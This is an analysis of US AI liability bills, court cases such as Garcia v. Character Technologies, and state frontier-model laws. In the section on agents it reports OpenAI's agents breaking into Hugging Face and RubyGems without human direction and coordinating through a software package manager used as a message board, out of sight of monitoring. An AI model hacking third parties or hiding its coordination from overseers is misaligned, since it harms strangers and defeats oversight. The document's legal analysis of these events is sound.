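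A duty of reasonable care has an advantage over a fixed list of duties because a developer usually knows more about its model than Congress does, and the duty can apply to dangers that nobody had thought of when the bill passed. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the technology industry, also expects liability to create demand for security, auditing and monitoring tools. It makes this argument about AI liability in general in *A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use*.

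The Act's endorsers include child-safety groups, the advocacy group Encode AI and the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group whose members would bring many of the suits. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Encode's Adam Billen calls Section 230 a "critical mistake" that the Act would keep Congress from repeating with AI. Senator Angus King became a cosponsor in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk. He had helped write the Romney-led framework, which gave lawsuits no role, so his support is some evidence that the framework's drafters did not oppose lawsuits.

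One endorser, Vered Horesh of the AI company Bria, said that the Act's greatest value lies in "creating clear, transparent standards for responsible development". Horesh seems to want more than the Act provides, since its only such standards are reasonable care and a product free of defects, and developers would learn what these require mostly from verdicts and settlements. The sponsors' claim that the Act prescribes no steps is true of the statute but not necessarily of its enforcement, because any plaintiff may seek an injunction, and a court could order a company to add a particular filter.

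### Blackburn's discussion draft

On March 18, 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a discussion draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Title VII reprints the AI LEAD Act almost word for word, including its short title and the odd phrase about each party's portion. An outline her office published in December 2025 had already described the same liability rules.

She made a few changes to the liability rules:

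- The draft uses the definition of AI from a 2020 federal statute, which is narrower than the AI LEAD Act's reference to any "algorithmic or computational methods". The maker of a simple sales spreadsheet would have a better argument that the law did not cover it.
- The liability title has no retroactivity clause. According to Senator Marsha Blackburn's office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, a summary of the draft, the law would generally take effect 180 days after enactment. Without clear language, courts presume that new liability applies only to later conduct.
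- It omits the findings, including the disputed one about teenagers' deaths, and the clause that protects stronger state laws.

Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) notes that Blackburn's draft would also repeal Section 230 after two years, which goes much further than the 2023 Hawley–Blumenthal bill. The draft also includes versions of the GUARD Act and of the Risk Evaluation Act's testing program, and a right to sue over unauthorized digital replicas of a person's voice or likeness.

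Title I would require chatbot developers to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would write rules on minimum safeguards and enforce them alongside state attorneys general. Injured users could not sue under Title I, but it might help them under Title VII, which keeps the AI LEAD Act's rule that a product is defective if it violates a product safety regulation. For example, if the FTC required chatbots to show a crisis line, a user injured by one that did not could cite the omission as a defect, provided a court accepted the FTC's rule as a product safety regulation. Together, the two titles would give developers something closer to the clear standards that Horesh wanted, but less of the flexibility that the AI LEAD Act's sponsors emphasized.

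*Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a release from Blackburn's office, presents the draft as "one federal rulebook" and an alternative to "AI amnesty". According to Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026), she had worked with the White House on it and expected further negotiation.

### Objections to the liability rules

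The Foundation for American Innovation objects that product liability traditionally belongs to state law, and calls a freestanding federal claim "a departure from the American legal tradition". It cites *Erie Railroad Co. v. Tompkins*, the 1938 case in which the Supreme Court held that there is no federal general common law. But *Erie* limits the law that federal judges may create, and Congress has created federal injury claims before, including a 1908 statute that lets railroad workers sue their employers. The objection is better as an argument that a federal claim would be unwise, since it would add another body of law to the ones companies already face.

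Mondaq's legal commentary *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* makes a similar point about Blackburn's draft, saying it contains "multiple overlapping liability theories" that federal, state and private plaintiffs could all use. Title I of the draft bars a state from starting a case against a company while the FTC is suing that company over the same violation. Neither Title VII nor the AI LEAD Act has such a rule, so the US Attorney General, several states and a class of users could sue one company at once over the same chatbot. Courts would normally stop users from collecting twice for the same injury, but the company would still pay to defend every case. A sponsor could fix this by copying the Title I rule.

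Retroactivity is harder to defend. Barnes & Thornburg warns that section 501 raises due process and fairness concerns. Courts have generally let Congress impose civil compensation for past conduct if it says so clearly and has a rational reason, so the clause might well survive for damages, but penalties would be more vulnerable. The sponsors' argument about incentives also counts against the clause, because a lawsuit cannot give a company an incentive to change a model it released in 2023. The best defense of section 501 is that people already hurt deserve a remedy too, and that a careless company could have expected to be liable under state law. That defense doesn't cover strict liability or purely financial losses in states that would not have allowed such claims.

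The deployer rules would also cause problems for open-source developers. Standard open-source licenses disclaim all liability, and section 201 might make those disclaimers unenforceable. A volunteer who gave away a model would be a developer under the Act. If he could not pay his share of a judgment, any business using his model could owe it. A business that licensed a model from a large company could usually leave the case, so cautious firms would have a reason to avoid free models. Supporters could reply that someone has to pay the injured customer, and the business chose the model. But Congress could reduce the problem by exempting people who publish free models, while keeping the businesses that use them liable.

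The White House took nearly the opposite position two days after Blackburn released her draft. In its framework, it asked Congress to stop states from penalizing developers for other people's unlawful use of their models, according to Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* (2026). The argument is that the maker of a general-purpose tool cannot supervise every user. The AI LEAD Act, by contrast, covers defects that cause harm during reasonably foreseeable misuse. A developer whose model helped a fraudster would have a good defense if the fraudster had evaded sensible safeguards in an unforeseeable way, but a weak one if thousands of others had already used the same trick.

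## Immunity in return for disclosure in the RISE Act

In June 2025, nine months before the White House published its framework, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act (S. 2081). It would make an AI developer immune from civil liability for its product's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish detailed documents about the product. Unlike the AI LEAD Act, which would give injured people a new claim against developers, the RISE Act would take away some of their existing claims.

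### Which developers, uses and errors

The bill's broad definition of a developer includes any company that trains or modifies an AI product, controls its design or intended uses, or sells it under its own brand. If a startup builds a legal research tool on another company's language model, both companies are developers.

The immunity applies only when the user is a "learned professional", meaning an individual who has specialized training, holds a license or similar authorization, owes clients a duty of care under professional standards, and exercises independent judgment when using tools. Most doctors, lawyers and licensed engineers would qualify, but a journalist or an unlicensed programmer would not, however skilled. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), a release from Senator Lummis's office, describes the bill as a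 reform for "professional-grade AI", but the bill's text covers any AI product. The immunity would apply when a doctor consulted a general chatbot about a patient, but not when the patient asked it the same question at home.

The requirement of independent judgment could put developers' immunity at risk. If a doctor copied a tool's answer into a patient's chart without thinking about it, the patient could argue that the doctor had exercised no judgment and that the developer therefore had no immunity. The developer would reply that the definition describes a type of professional, not how that professional acted in a particular case. The reply seems right, since the rest of the definition concerns training and license, but a court could accept either argument.

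An "error" is an output, action or omission that is false, misleading or incomplete in a way that "a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm", or any failure to do something the product represents itself as able to do. Foreseeability is an odd condition for an immunity because, read literally, it protects a developer that could have foreseen the harm but not one that could not. Developers would probably rely on the second part of the definition, which does not require foreseeability.

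The immunity covers negligence and strict liability claims, whoever brings them. If an engineer used an AI tool to check a footbridge and the bridge fell on a passer-by, the passer-by could not sue the tool's developer, even though she was never the engineer's client. The engineer probably could not make the developer share the cost either, because his claim would also seek to hold the developer liable for the error.

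### What the developer must publish

Before deploying the product, the developer must release two public documents and then keep them up to date:

- A model card describes the training data sources, evaluation methods, performance, intended uses, limitations and safeguards against errors.
- A model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behavior. It includes the system prompt (text that the model receives before the user's question), any "constitution" that guided training, and the instructions for human raters whose feedback trained the model.

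The developer must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations, failure modes and appropriate uses. The developer may redact the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing.

For a chatbot, this would be a lot of information, since companies do not usually publish their instructions to raters. A program that only labels X-rays may have no system prompt or constitution, so its specification could be almost empty and the model card would matter much more. A startup that builds on someone else's model may not know what data the model was trained on. As VentureBeat (2025) points out, the startup's engineers would have to confirm that every upstream vendor had published the required documents.

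### What ends the protection

A developer is not immune for recklessness or willful misconduct. If it knowingly hid from doctors that its tool often gave children adult doses, a court would very likely find at least recklessness.

The developer must also update its documents within 30 days of deploying a new version or discovering a new and material failure mode. A late developer loses its immunity only if the missing update proximately causes a harm that occurs after the deadline. This is more lenient than VentureBeat's summary, in which missing the deadline is enough to lose the immunity. For a failure mode, the 30 days start only when the developer discovers it, so a company that stopped testing after release would have fewer deadlines to meet.

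The bill would override state-law claims against a developer that qualifies for immunity. It would preserve claims for fraud, knowing misrepresentation, and conduct outside professional use. Professionals would remain liable under existing malpractice law.

Under the RISE Act, a state could still require developers to test their products or publish safety plans, and could regulate how doctors use those products. But it could not hold an immune developer liable for the errors the bill covers, and that liability may be the part of state law that matters most to a patient. The AI Now Institute's *Reject Federal Sandbox and Civil Immunity Bills* overstates the RISE Act's effect by grouping it with bills that "function as a moratorium" on state AI laws.

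### A missed tumor

Suppose a radiologist uses an AI tool to read a patient's chest scan. The tool marks the scan as clear, the radiologist agrees, and a tumor goes untreated for a year. The patient's losses come to $1 million.

| Situation | Developer | Radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Documents up to date, radiologist careless | Immune | Liable |
| Documents up to date, radiologist careful | Immune | Not liable |
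| Update overdue, and it would have prevented the harm | Liable if the patient proves negligence or a defect | Liable if careless |
| Update overdue, but it would have made no difference | Immune | Liable if careless |
| Patient used the tool directly | Liable if the patient proves negligence or a defect | Not involved |

When the documents are up to date, the patient's compensation depends on whether the radiologist is liable. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that most legal experts hold the human professional responsible for the final decision when AI only assists. If the model card warned that the tool misses tumors near the heart and the radiologist didn't look there, the patient has a strong malpractice claim. But *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* explains that a doctor is liable only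 if she departed from the standard of care and this caused the injury. If most competent radiologists would also have missed the tumor, she owes nothing. Under the RISE Act, the patient would then bear the whole loss himself, whereas without it he could at least try a product liability claim against the developer.

Now suppose the developer discovers on March 1 that the tool performs badly on scans from one brand of machine. It has until March 31 to update its documents but does not. On April 10 the radiologist scans the patient on one of those machines. To defeat the immunity, the patient must show that an update would have changed the outcome, for instance because the radiologist would have read the scan herself before looking at the tool's result. If she testifies that she has never opened a model card, the developer may keep its immunity, because she would not have seen the update. The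 patient could answer that the hospital's purchasing staff would have seen it and stopped using the tool on those machines. Even if he wins on this point, he must still prove his claim under state law.

A scan on March 20 would be harder to classify. The developer knew of the fault but still had 11 days to disclose it. But the tumor kept growing after the deadline, so the patient could argue that an update on March 31 would have led the hospital to recheck recent scans.

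If the patient had uploaded the scan to the developer's consumer app and received the same wrong answer, the RISE Act would not apply, and he could sue the developer under ordinary state law. The company might argue that its terms told users to see a doctor. The Act also seems not to cover a system that acts without any professional. The American Medical Association's resolution *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026) mentions a Utah pilot in which a company's AI renews prescriptions independently. No learned professional uses that tool, so the Act would probably not protect its developer from liability for its mistakes.

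### Lummis's case for the bill

Lummis argues that current law exposes developers to lawsuits even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that differences between state laws discourage investment in such tools. She says the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI" because developers must disclose their specifications. Doctors and lawyers could then make informed choices about which tools to use, and they would remain "ultimately responsible" for their advice. She also presented the bill as a check on AI companies. VentureBeat reported that when she announced it on X, she wrote that "we can't let labs write the rules in the shadows".

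Existing law partly supports this division of labor. In most states a drug company can meet its duty to warn by warning the prescribing doctor, who knows the patient and decides on the treatment. But that rule covers only warnings, so a patient can often still claim that the drug was badly made or designed. The RISE Act would block almost any claim over a covered error.

The bill would give developers less certainty than Lummis suggests. A model card must be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers", but no agency would certify that it was. A developer would learn whether it qualified for immunity only after being sued, when the plaintiff's expert could present a competitor's better card. As with Section 230's good-faith defense, the outcome would often depend on disputed facts, so a judge might not be able to dismiss the case early. Congress could fix this by having an agency set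 a template for model cards.

Lummis's release also states that the bill clarifies professionals' duty to verify the output of AI tools. The bill has no such clause. Its findings mention professionals' obligation to understand their tools, but findings are not legally binding.

### The burden on professionals and patients

The AMA reports in *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* that liability for AI that performs poorly is among physicians' most significant concerns. In a JAMA Health Forum brief described by Medical Economics, researchers at Johns Hopkins and the University of Texas at Austin argue that assistive AI is already shifting liability onto physicians and could lead to burnout. Neither publication is about the RISE Act, but the bill would probably make the problem worse.

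Suppose a jury awarded $1 million for the missed tumor and found the developer 70 percent responsible and the radiologist 30 percent. Without the bill, the developer would pay $700,000 and the radiologist $300,000. With it, the radiologist might owe the full $1 million in a state with joint and several liability. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the patient might collect just $300,000.

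Defenders of the bill usually point out that it adds no duty to professionals, who already answer for their decisions, carry insurance and can refuse a tool with a poor record. But refusing may also expose them to liability, since some lawyers expect courts to find doctors negligent for ignoring AI tools once these become standard.

Under AMA policy, liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and prevent harm, and physicians should not be liable if they had no reason to know of problems with a tool. The documents disclosed under the RISE Act would help physicians avoid bad tools, but would also give them reason to know of a tool's problems. Each limitation listed on a model card could become evidence against a physician who overlooked it.

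Congress has traded immunity for conditions before, as in the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. Vaccine makers were leaving the market because of lawsuits, much as Lummis fears that lawsuits deter investment in AI. The Supreme Court held in 2011 that the act bars claims over a vaccine's design, but the act also created a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured children without proof that anyone was careless. The RISE Act has no such fund, so the patient with the careful radiologist would lose his claim and get nothing in its place. Vaccines also need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale, whereas immunity under the RISE Act does not depend on any regulator's approval. The FDA does review AI tools that count as medical devices, but a doctor's general chatbot or a lawyer's research tool usually gets no such review. A closer precedent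 may be the 1998 copyright law that protects websites from damages over users' uploads if they remove infringing material after a complaint, although the RISE Act requires a developer only to disclose a problem, not to fix it.

### Whether disclosure is enough

Comparing a model card with those of industry peers is a weak test if the peers disclose little. *RiskRAG* (2025) counted about 450,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, as of July 2024. Only 64,000 had sections on risk, and 2,672 of those sections were unique. However, many models on the site are hobby projects or copies, so the figures are weak evidence about commercial medical tools. The bill also lists what a card must contain, so a card that omitted risks would fail regardless of what other companies disclosed. A card that covers every item vaguely is a more realistic worry. The AMA's policy calls for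 much more specific information, including the demographic diversity of the training data and validation by clinical experts in the population the tool will serve.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, wrote on X that his team had advised Lummis's office on the draft and "tentatively" endorsed the result. According to VentureBeat, he had three reservations. He thought that 30 days could be too long in a crisis, that companies might redact too much under the guise of protecting intellectual property, and that a company could accept liability and keep its specification secret. The bill partly addresses the concern about redactions by barring any that relate to safety, though nobody would check them until a lawsuit.

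Disclosure also does not by itself make a product safer. A developer that published that its tool misses one small tumor in five could leave the fault unfixed and stay immune, provided a court did not consider this reckless. A supporter of the bill could reply that the developer would still have reason to fix it, because hospitals would buy a better tool and publishing such a number is embarrassing. This is plausible where buyers can compare several products, but less so for a solo practitioner who uses whatever tool came with her records software.

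Other proposals for conditional protection would require more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes safe harbors for companies that find violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them. In 2024 Representative Greg Murphy, a North Carolina Republican, suggested protecting both doctors and the AI products they use if both joined a program tracking patient outcomes, according to Politico's *Who pays when AI steers your doctor wrong?* The program would have produced evidence about which tools harm patients. Trial lawyers promised to fight the plan because injured people would still bear the cost.

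Dean Ball's draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, separates disclosure from immunity. Developers with at least 25 million monthly users whose products minors might use would have to publish a specification of their model's behavior. Those spending $1 billion on frontier research over three years would have to publish a safety framework. The FTC could seek penalties from companies that did not comply, and injured people would keep their ordinary claims. For the largest developers, this would close the loophole Kokotajlo identified, since they could not choose secrecy. But a company selling a diagnostic tool to 200 hospitals would fall far below both thresholds and would not have to publish anything, whereas the RISE Act would at least give it a reason to.

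## Whether people harmed by AI need a new federal claim

The RISE Act would remove some of the state-law claims available to injured people, and the AI LEAD Act would add a federal claim. The effect of either bill would depend on what a person harmed by an AI system can already win in court.

The Progressive Policy Institute (2025), a think tank close to centrist Democrats, argues that AI is "just a tool" and that state officials can already punish its fraudulent or deceptive use. It considers new private rights of action unwise. However, state penalties would not compensate people who were hurt. DT Next's *Product liability*, a reprint of a New York Times editorial, makes a better case for relying on existing law. Lawsuits forced the makers of cars, tobacco and opioids to change how they did business, and the editorial calls for people to start suing AI companies so that judges can apply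 existing law to actual cases. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), which opposes the AI LEAD Act, names two pending chatbot cases that could settle what duty of care developers owe.

The Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* claims that consumers currently have "no clear path to accountability". Supporters of a federal claim worry that plaintiffs will lose before a jury hears any evidence of carelessness. A judge could rule that software is not a product, that Section 230 protects the developer, that a chatbot's output is constitutionally protected speech, or that the software's link to the injury is too remote. But according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the head of the American Association for Justice, the trial lawyers' group, said that the AI LEAD Act "confirms" that victims can go before a judge and jury. The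 word "confirms" suggests that she thinks they already can.

### The ruling in Garcia

The most important test so far is a lawsuit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024. He had spent months talking to Character.AI chatbots, mainly ones imitating *Game of Thrones* characters. Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked. According to *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025), she alleged that many of the chatbots insisted they were real people and that the app was rated suitable for children of 12. A therapist who didn't know about the app had blamed social media for the boy's decline.

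The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, but in May 2025 she let almost all of it proceed. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she dismissed only a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, because Garcia had not properly alleged outrageous conduct. She had to take Garcia's allegations as true, so she did not decide whether the chatbot caused the boy's death.

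Quimbee's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary for law students, explains that the company argued its app was a service, not a product. This matters because strict liability generally applies to products, while someone injured by a service usually has to prove negligence. Conway allowed the product claims insofar as they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas its characters expressed. A complaint that an app does not check users' ages clearly concerns its design, but a complaint about a character's personality is harder to classify, because users experience a language model's design only through its words. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) cautiously describes the holding as meaning that the app "may be considered to be a product".

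Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' First Amendment right to receive the chatbots' words, much as a beer seller was once allowed to argue on behalf of young men whom a state had barred from buying beer. But the company still had to show that the words were speech. It compared its chatbots to video game characters and to people on social media, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining how they were alike. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage".

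Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, stresses the words "at this stage". The free-speech group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls Conway's analysis cursory and notes that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argues that the ruling is wrong. The critics are right that courts have usually rejected suits blaming a film or a song for a suicide. But Conway held only that these defendants had not shown that chatbot output is protected, so a developer with a better brief could win the point in a later case.

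Conway also accepted, for now, that Google could be liable under Florida law as a component maker. Garcia had alleged that Google contributed technology to the app and that the app could not have run without Google's cloud computing, and Conway found this sufficient. She reached the same conclusion about a claim that Google had knowingly helped distribute a defective product.

Conway's decision, like the Meta advertising ruling, binds no other judge, though Tech Justice Law Project, which represents Garcia, called it "truly historic". State law determines whether an app is a product, so the Florida Supreme Court could reject Conway's answer, and courts in Texas or Ohio could reach their own. Whether chatbot output is speech is a constitutional question, which only the US Supreme Court can settle for the whole country.

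### Settlement and bankruptcy

The company sought permission to appeal before the case ended, which defendants normally cannot do, and FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) backed the request. In early 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several suits by families, including some in Colorado, Florida, Texas and New York, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). Because of the settlement, no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Developers have good reason to settle such cases, because a precedent that other families could cite would cost them much more than paying one family.

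Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month and hoped to use the proceedings to resolve all the legal claims against it, including state investigations, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. A family that sued now would generally have to compete with the company's other creditors, and a new federal claim would not change that. The component theory against Google, already available under state law, would probably help the family more.

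### Suits still waiting for rulings

*Garcia* remains the ruling lawyers cite. In November 2026, the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* used it as the example of courts starting to treat AI systems as products. Other suits raise the same questions, and several raise harder ones.

| Suit | What the plaintiff claims | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Defective design, wrongful death, deceptive practices | Mostly survived dismissal in May 2025; settled in early 2026 |
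| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Negligence and strict liability over a 16-year-old's death | Undecided in October 2025 |
| *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings* | Product liability, negligence and privacy violations over sexual deepfakes | Undecided in February 2026 |
| Kentucky and Pennsylvania against Character.AI | Harm to children; a chatbot that posed as a psychiatrist | Filed in January and May 2026; company seeks to resolve claims in bankruptcy |
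| Widow of a Florida State University shooting victim against OpenAI | ChatGPT helped the suspect plan the attack | Pending in late 2026 |
| Florida against OpenAI and Sam Altman | A dangerous product, with false claims about its safety | Florida was seeking an injunction in November 2026 |

*St. Clair* tests whether product law protects someone who never used the product. The plaintiff alleges that a chatbot altered photographs of her into sexually explicit images at the request of unnamed users. She pleaded the standard product claims, including failure to warn (Stone 2026, *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?*). A warning seems unlikely to have helped her, because its readers would have been the people making the images. Her design claim is stronger, because a filter that refuses to undress real people is an obvious safer alternative. The company could blame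 the users' prompts and invoke Section 230 on the same ground, though Judge Seeborg's reasoning in the Meta advertising case would help her respond.

In the Florida State University case, causation will probably be the main obstacle, because OpenAI can blame the gunman unless his crime was foreseeable. The widow's best evidence would be the suspect's conversations, if they made his intentions plain. The state suits mostly avoid the question of whether a chatbot is a product. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that Pennsylvania sued over a chatbot that allegedly gave a fake license number, and a state can sue over such a false statement without proving a design defect.

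### When an agent harms a stranger

An AI agent takes a goal, breaks it into steps and carries them out with tools such as a web browser or a company's login details. The *AI Liability Report* (2025) from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that agents pose distinct risks because they have open-ended abilities and make their own decisions. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Dickinson Wright describes others, including a May attack on RubyGems, a registry of software packages. Independent researchers tied that attack to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI said it was investigating. By November OpenAI had notified "dozens of third parties" about what its agents had done.

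Suppose an AI agent breaks into a small web-hosting company while trying to finish an unrelated task, and the company spends $40,000 on repairs. The company had no contract with the developer and never saw a warning or a promise. Its loss is purely financial, and many state courts refuse negligence claims over such losses between strangers.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, lets a victim sue over losses of at least $5,000. But it generally requires intentional access to a computer, and Dickinson Wright points out that a company may not have known its AI agent was breaking in. Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* calls this a "potential loophole" and suggests that prosecutors test it in court.

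Some lawyers think courts can close the gap without Congress. According to Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own*, the law professor Daniel Gervais and John Nay of Stanford argue that courts have always inferred intent from conduct and attributed it to corporations, which have no minds. They would have a judge consider, among other factors, how far the agent went beyond its instructions and whether it continued despite obstacles. No court has to adopt their proposal. California has gone further with AB 316, a statute that bars defendants in civil cases from arguing that the AI acted autonomously. It leaves other defenses available, including causation and foreseeability, so the hosting company would still have to prove its case.

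At a congressional panel in October, Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, said, "the lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company". Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that Rieke considered negligence, product liability and the FTC's ban on unfair practices a starting point. But the panelists warned that existing law gives no straightforward answer when nobody intended the harm.

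The AI LEAD Act might do little for the hosting company, although its definition of harm includes financial loss. Its design standard applies at the time of sale or distribution, and OpenAI has attributed the Hugging Face attack mainly to a research model that it used only internally. A developer could argue that it had neither sold nor distributed such a model. The Act also gives individuals the right to sue, which may exclude corporations.

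### The Hawley–Murphy bill and the CLAIM Act

Two proposals from October 2026 address agents directly. Senators Hawley and Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1. It works through the existing hacking law and treats the operator, who runs an agent, differently from the developer:

- An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss, in MeriTalk's description. An agent has no state of mind that a court could call reckless. Hawley probably means recklessness by the operator, since he wrote that users would be liable when they deploy agents "in a reckless way", as MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports.
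- A developer would be liable, in civil and criminal cases, if it knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

Hawley's article described developers as liable for "reckless" design, but the bill sets a lower standard. A reckless company knows of a serious risk and ignores it, whereas a company can have "reason to know" of a risk it never noticed. That is close to negligence, which is a normal basis for compensation but an unusual one for prison. Murphy nevertheless said the bill would make the heads of AI companies "develop responsibly or face prison time". Keith's panelists warned against automatically assigning criminal intent to a developer because its agent broke the law. The sponsors could keep the "reason to know" standard for civil suits and require recklessness for prosecutions.

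The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could sue to stop violations. Private victims could presumably use the hacking law's existing civil claim, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the bill as creating causes of action against operators and developers. If so, the hosting company would have to prove that the developer's safeguards were unreasonable, but no longer that anyone intended the break-in.

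In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was both developer and operator, and it would have struggled to deny knowing that its models could hack. The dispute would be over its safeguards. Soham Mehta of the Foundation for American Innovation told Keith's panel that the agents had used a software package manager as a message board during a training run between May and July. If they coordinated there for weeks before anyone stopped them, a jury could well find OpenAI's monitoring unreasonable. OpenAI would reply that nobody had seen such behavior before.

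RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) objects that the people who commit a crime should answer for it, and compares the bill to making a carmaker pay when robbers escape in its car. The comparison fits a human hacker who directs an agent, although even then the bill would require only reasonable safeguards. It doesn't fit the attack on Hugging Face, in which no human told the agents to break in. The article also warns that heavy liability would slow American companies in competing with China.

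Six days after the senators, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published her own discussion draft. Its short title, the CLAIM Act, stands for Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct, according to Targeted News Service. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm by their agents. Trahan started with the injured party's lawsuit, whereas Hawley and Murphy added to a criminal statute. Crowell & Moring's summary describes both proposals as covering hacking and gives no standard of fault for Trahan's. A negligence standard would help the hosting company mainly by removing the doubts about duty and financial loss. Strict liability would help a small victim much more, because the company would not have to examine the developer's safeguards, and the developer holds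 the evidence about them.

### What Congress could and could not settle

A federal claim could settle for the whole country whether AI systems are products. Judge Conway's ruling in *Garcia* is one trial judge's view of Florida law, and it could take many years for state supreme courts to answer the question one at a time. Congress could also allow recovery for financial loss in states that refuse it and create a duty to strangers harmed by AI agents. The case for a federal claim is stronger for these last two purposes than for chatbot harms, since *Garcia* suggests that a grieving family can at least get past a motion to dismiss.

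Congress could do much less about speech. If chatbot output is protected speech, the First Amendment limits a federal claim just as it limits a state one. Section 230 can also block federal civil claims, so a new claim would need an exemption like the one in S. 1993 to be safe from it. The AI LEAD Act would still require the family to prove that the chatbot was a proximate cause of the injury.

Rulings for plaintiffs would weaken the case for a federal claim, especially if they came from appeals courts and addressed whether AI systems are products. A state supreme court decision that a chatbot is a product would matter far more than another ruling like *Garcia*, as would a judgment for a hacked company in an ordinary negligence suit. The American Law Institute is also drafting principles on liability for AI, which could make state courts' rulings more consistent. Mark Geistfeld, who leads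 the project, says in Ballard Spahr's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* that the project aims to determine what existing law, "properly adapted to this new technology, would require". He compares proving causation in AI cases to proving it in drug and toxic exposure cases, where courts already accept evidence about probabilities.

An appellate ruling that a chatbot is a service would strengthen the case for the AI LEAD Act, and the case for the Hawley–Murphy bill would be stronger if a court dismissed a claim because no human intended an agent's break-in. The first test of the intent question may be a suit against OpenAI by the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, which relies on California's computer access law. Dickinson Wright groups that law with statutes that generally require knowing or intentional conduct. But a judge might avoid the question by finding that the nonprofit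 was not itself a victim of the agents.

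## Duties and penalties in the state frontier statutes

While Congress debated its bills, California (September 2025), New York (December 2025) and Illinois (July 2026) enacted laws on the developers of the largest AI models. Each relies mainly on disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents, and the state attorney general can seek a penalty if it does not. None of the three laws gives people injured by AI a new right to sue.

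California had first considered a stricter bill, state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to take reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risks of "critical harm", such as mass casualties. Its largest penalties applied if a violation killed or injured someone, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could then have sought up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost, whether or not they were used in risky settings. An analysis by the California Legislature describes SB 1047 as the earlier attempt to address the same models as SB 53, the 2025 law that Newsom signed.

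### Which developers the laws cover

SB 53 regulates "frontier developers", defined as anyone who has trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold that the Romney group also used. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), all frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model and report serious incidents, but only large ones need a safety plan.

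New York first used spending instead of revenue to decide which developers to cover. The RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on December 19, 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. The text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), also counted some cheaper models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output. On March 27, 2026, Hochul signed an amendment she had negotiated with legislators, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the whole text, dropped the distillation provision and adopted California's revenue threshold, which Illinois also uses in SB 315.

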